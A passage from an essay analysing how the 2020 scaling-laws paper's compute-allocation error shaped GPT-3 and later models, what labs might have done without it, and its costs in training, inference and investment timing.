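Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the practice of training models on 300 billion tokens to both the 2020 scaling laws paper and the way GPT-3 was trained. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and several other models. Both can be right, since the law shaped GPT-3 and other developers then imitated GPT-3. They would probably have done so even if OpenAI had kept the scaling laws paper private, because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives GPT-3's size and token count.

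### What laboratories would have done without it

The error slowed progress only if laboratories would otherwise have split their compute better between model size and training data, and their earlier choices varied enormously. The GPT-3 paper reports that one of OpenAI's smaller models, with about 3 billion parameters, took about 50 petaflop/s-days to train, as did RoBERTa-Large, an older Facebook model with 355 million. By the usual 6 × N × D rule, RoBERTa-Large must have processed about 2 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or well over 5,000 per parameter. A GPT-style model trained at that ratio would need roughly ten times the necessary compute, a much greater waste than GPT-3's. The tenfold estimate is only a rough guide, since RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words and saw the same text many times.

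By early 2020, though, developers had already moved most of the way toward larger models. The compute figures for T5-11B and Turing-NLG imply roughly 45 and 9 tokens per parameter, on either side of DeepMind's figure of 20. By the corrected formula, both models were within about 10 percent of the best efficiency. Nobody had planned this, and a developer that wanted headlines for the largest parameter count might still have made the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-3. But a developer that enlarged Turing-NLG and its data together would have done better than one that copied GPT-3.

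The other rules available in the literature were also better than OpenAI's. Komatsuzaki's rule of 5 tokens per parameter would have wasted less than 20 percent of GPT-3's compute. Baidu's relation between data and model size implied training on far more text than OpenAI used.

For GPT-3's compute, the corrected formula gives an ideal model of about 53 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. OpenAI had assembled only about 500 billion tokens, but it could have removed most of the waste by training a model of about 105 billion parameters on all of them once. Instead, it trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, using less than half of its largest source, a filtered collection of web pages. OpenAI also trained a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the full 300 billion tokens, or 23 per parameter. That made it nearly ideal for the smaller amount of compute it used, though OpenAI apparently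 didn't know this in 2020.

It is harder to guess whether anyone would have written the Chinchilla paper without a rule to correct. DeepMind had a practical reason to ask how large a model to train, because a laboratory usually knows its compute budget in advance and can train its largest model only once. Komatsuzaki had asked much the same question in 2019, before OpenAI's paper appeared. But Hoffmann and colleagues took the idea of a power law between compute and model size partly from the 2020 paper, and their sharp disagreement with it made their result more important to publish.

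Without the 2020 paper, DeepMind might have first measured the scaling law in 2021, while it was deciding what to train after Gopher. With models as large as the ones it used for Chinchilla, it would probably have got the split of compute between model size and training data about right. It might also have waited longer, since a laboratory that has never seen a scaling law is less likely to do 400 training runs to measure one. The 2020 error went uncorrected for 26 months, and I doubt a correct rule would have come much sooner if OpenAI had never run its experiments.

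### Did the exact split matter?

The error may have mattered little compared with the growth in compute that the belief in scale brought about. Hoffmann and colleagues, who had reason to stress the mistake, write that the 2020 power law led the field to train ever larger models. If so, the 2020 paper led developers to use many times more compute, and its error wasted a third to two-thirds of it. Even with a perfect split of compute between model size and training data, Turing-NLG would have needed about 12 times its budget to reach GPT-3's loss, so a developer that used much more compute came out well ahead even with the wrong split.

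Other choices also mattered more than the split between parameters and training tokens. Gopher had 60 percent more parameters than GPT-3 and the same number of tokens, yet it scored 60.0 percent on MMLU to GPT-3's 43.9. That gain is about twice the one from Gopher to Chinchilla. The corrected formula predicts that GPT-3 and Gopher would differ in loss by only about 0.01, so most of the improvement presumably came from better text and training methods.

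The financial cost of the error was also modest, although Pearce and Song write of "vast amounts of compute" used inefficiently. If half the compute in the nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B was wasted, the developers lost about $5 million to $45 million, based on Rethink Priorities' cost estimates. That is very little compared with what the industry spent after ChatGPT.

This leaves out the cost of running the models. A model with 41 billion parameters needs less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute per token and fits on fewer chips. OpenAI and its customers paid for the extra parameters every time somebody used GPT-3. Developers now often go well past 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, because a small model with extra training is cheap to run. The 2020 rule led to models that were too large, which was the more expensive mistake for a company that hoped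 to sell access to them. It may have held back early revenue more than research.

The correction may even have encouraged investment. Under the 2020 laws, data grew so slowly relative to model size that the trend had to break down not far beyond GPT-3. Growing data as fast as model size removed that particular limit, and some observers in 2022 thought this made large training runs more attractive.

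Whether the error cancelled the speed-up depends on whether one dates model performance or investment. Suppose the scaling work and GPT-3 together led DeepMind to train Gopher six months early. Gopher used twice the compute it needed, which would have offset four or five of those months. DeepMind would then have reached Gopher's level of loss only a month or two sooner than with a later run that split compute well between model size and training data, but it would still have committed the people and chips six months early. The inefficiency was also temporary. After March 2022, any developer could adopt the better split in its next training run and keep the clusters, staff and experience it had gained from earlier runs.
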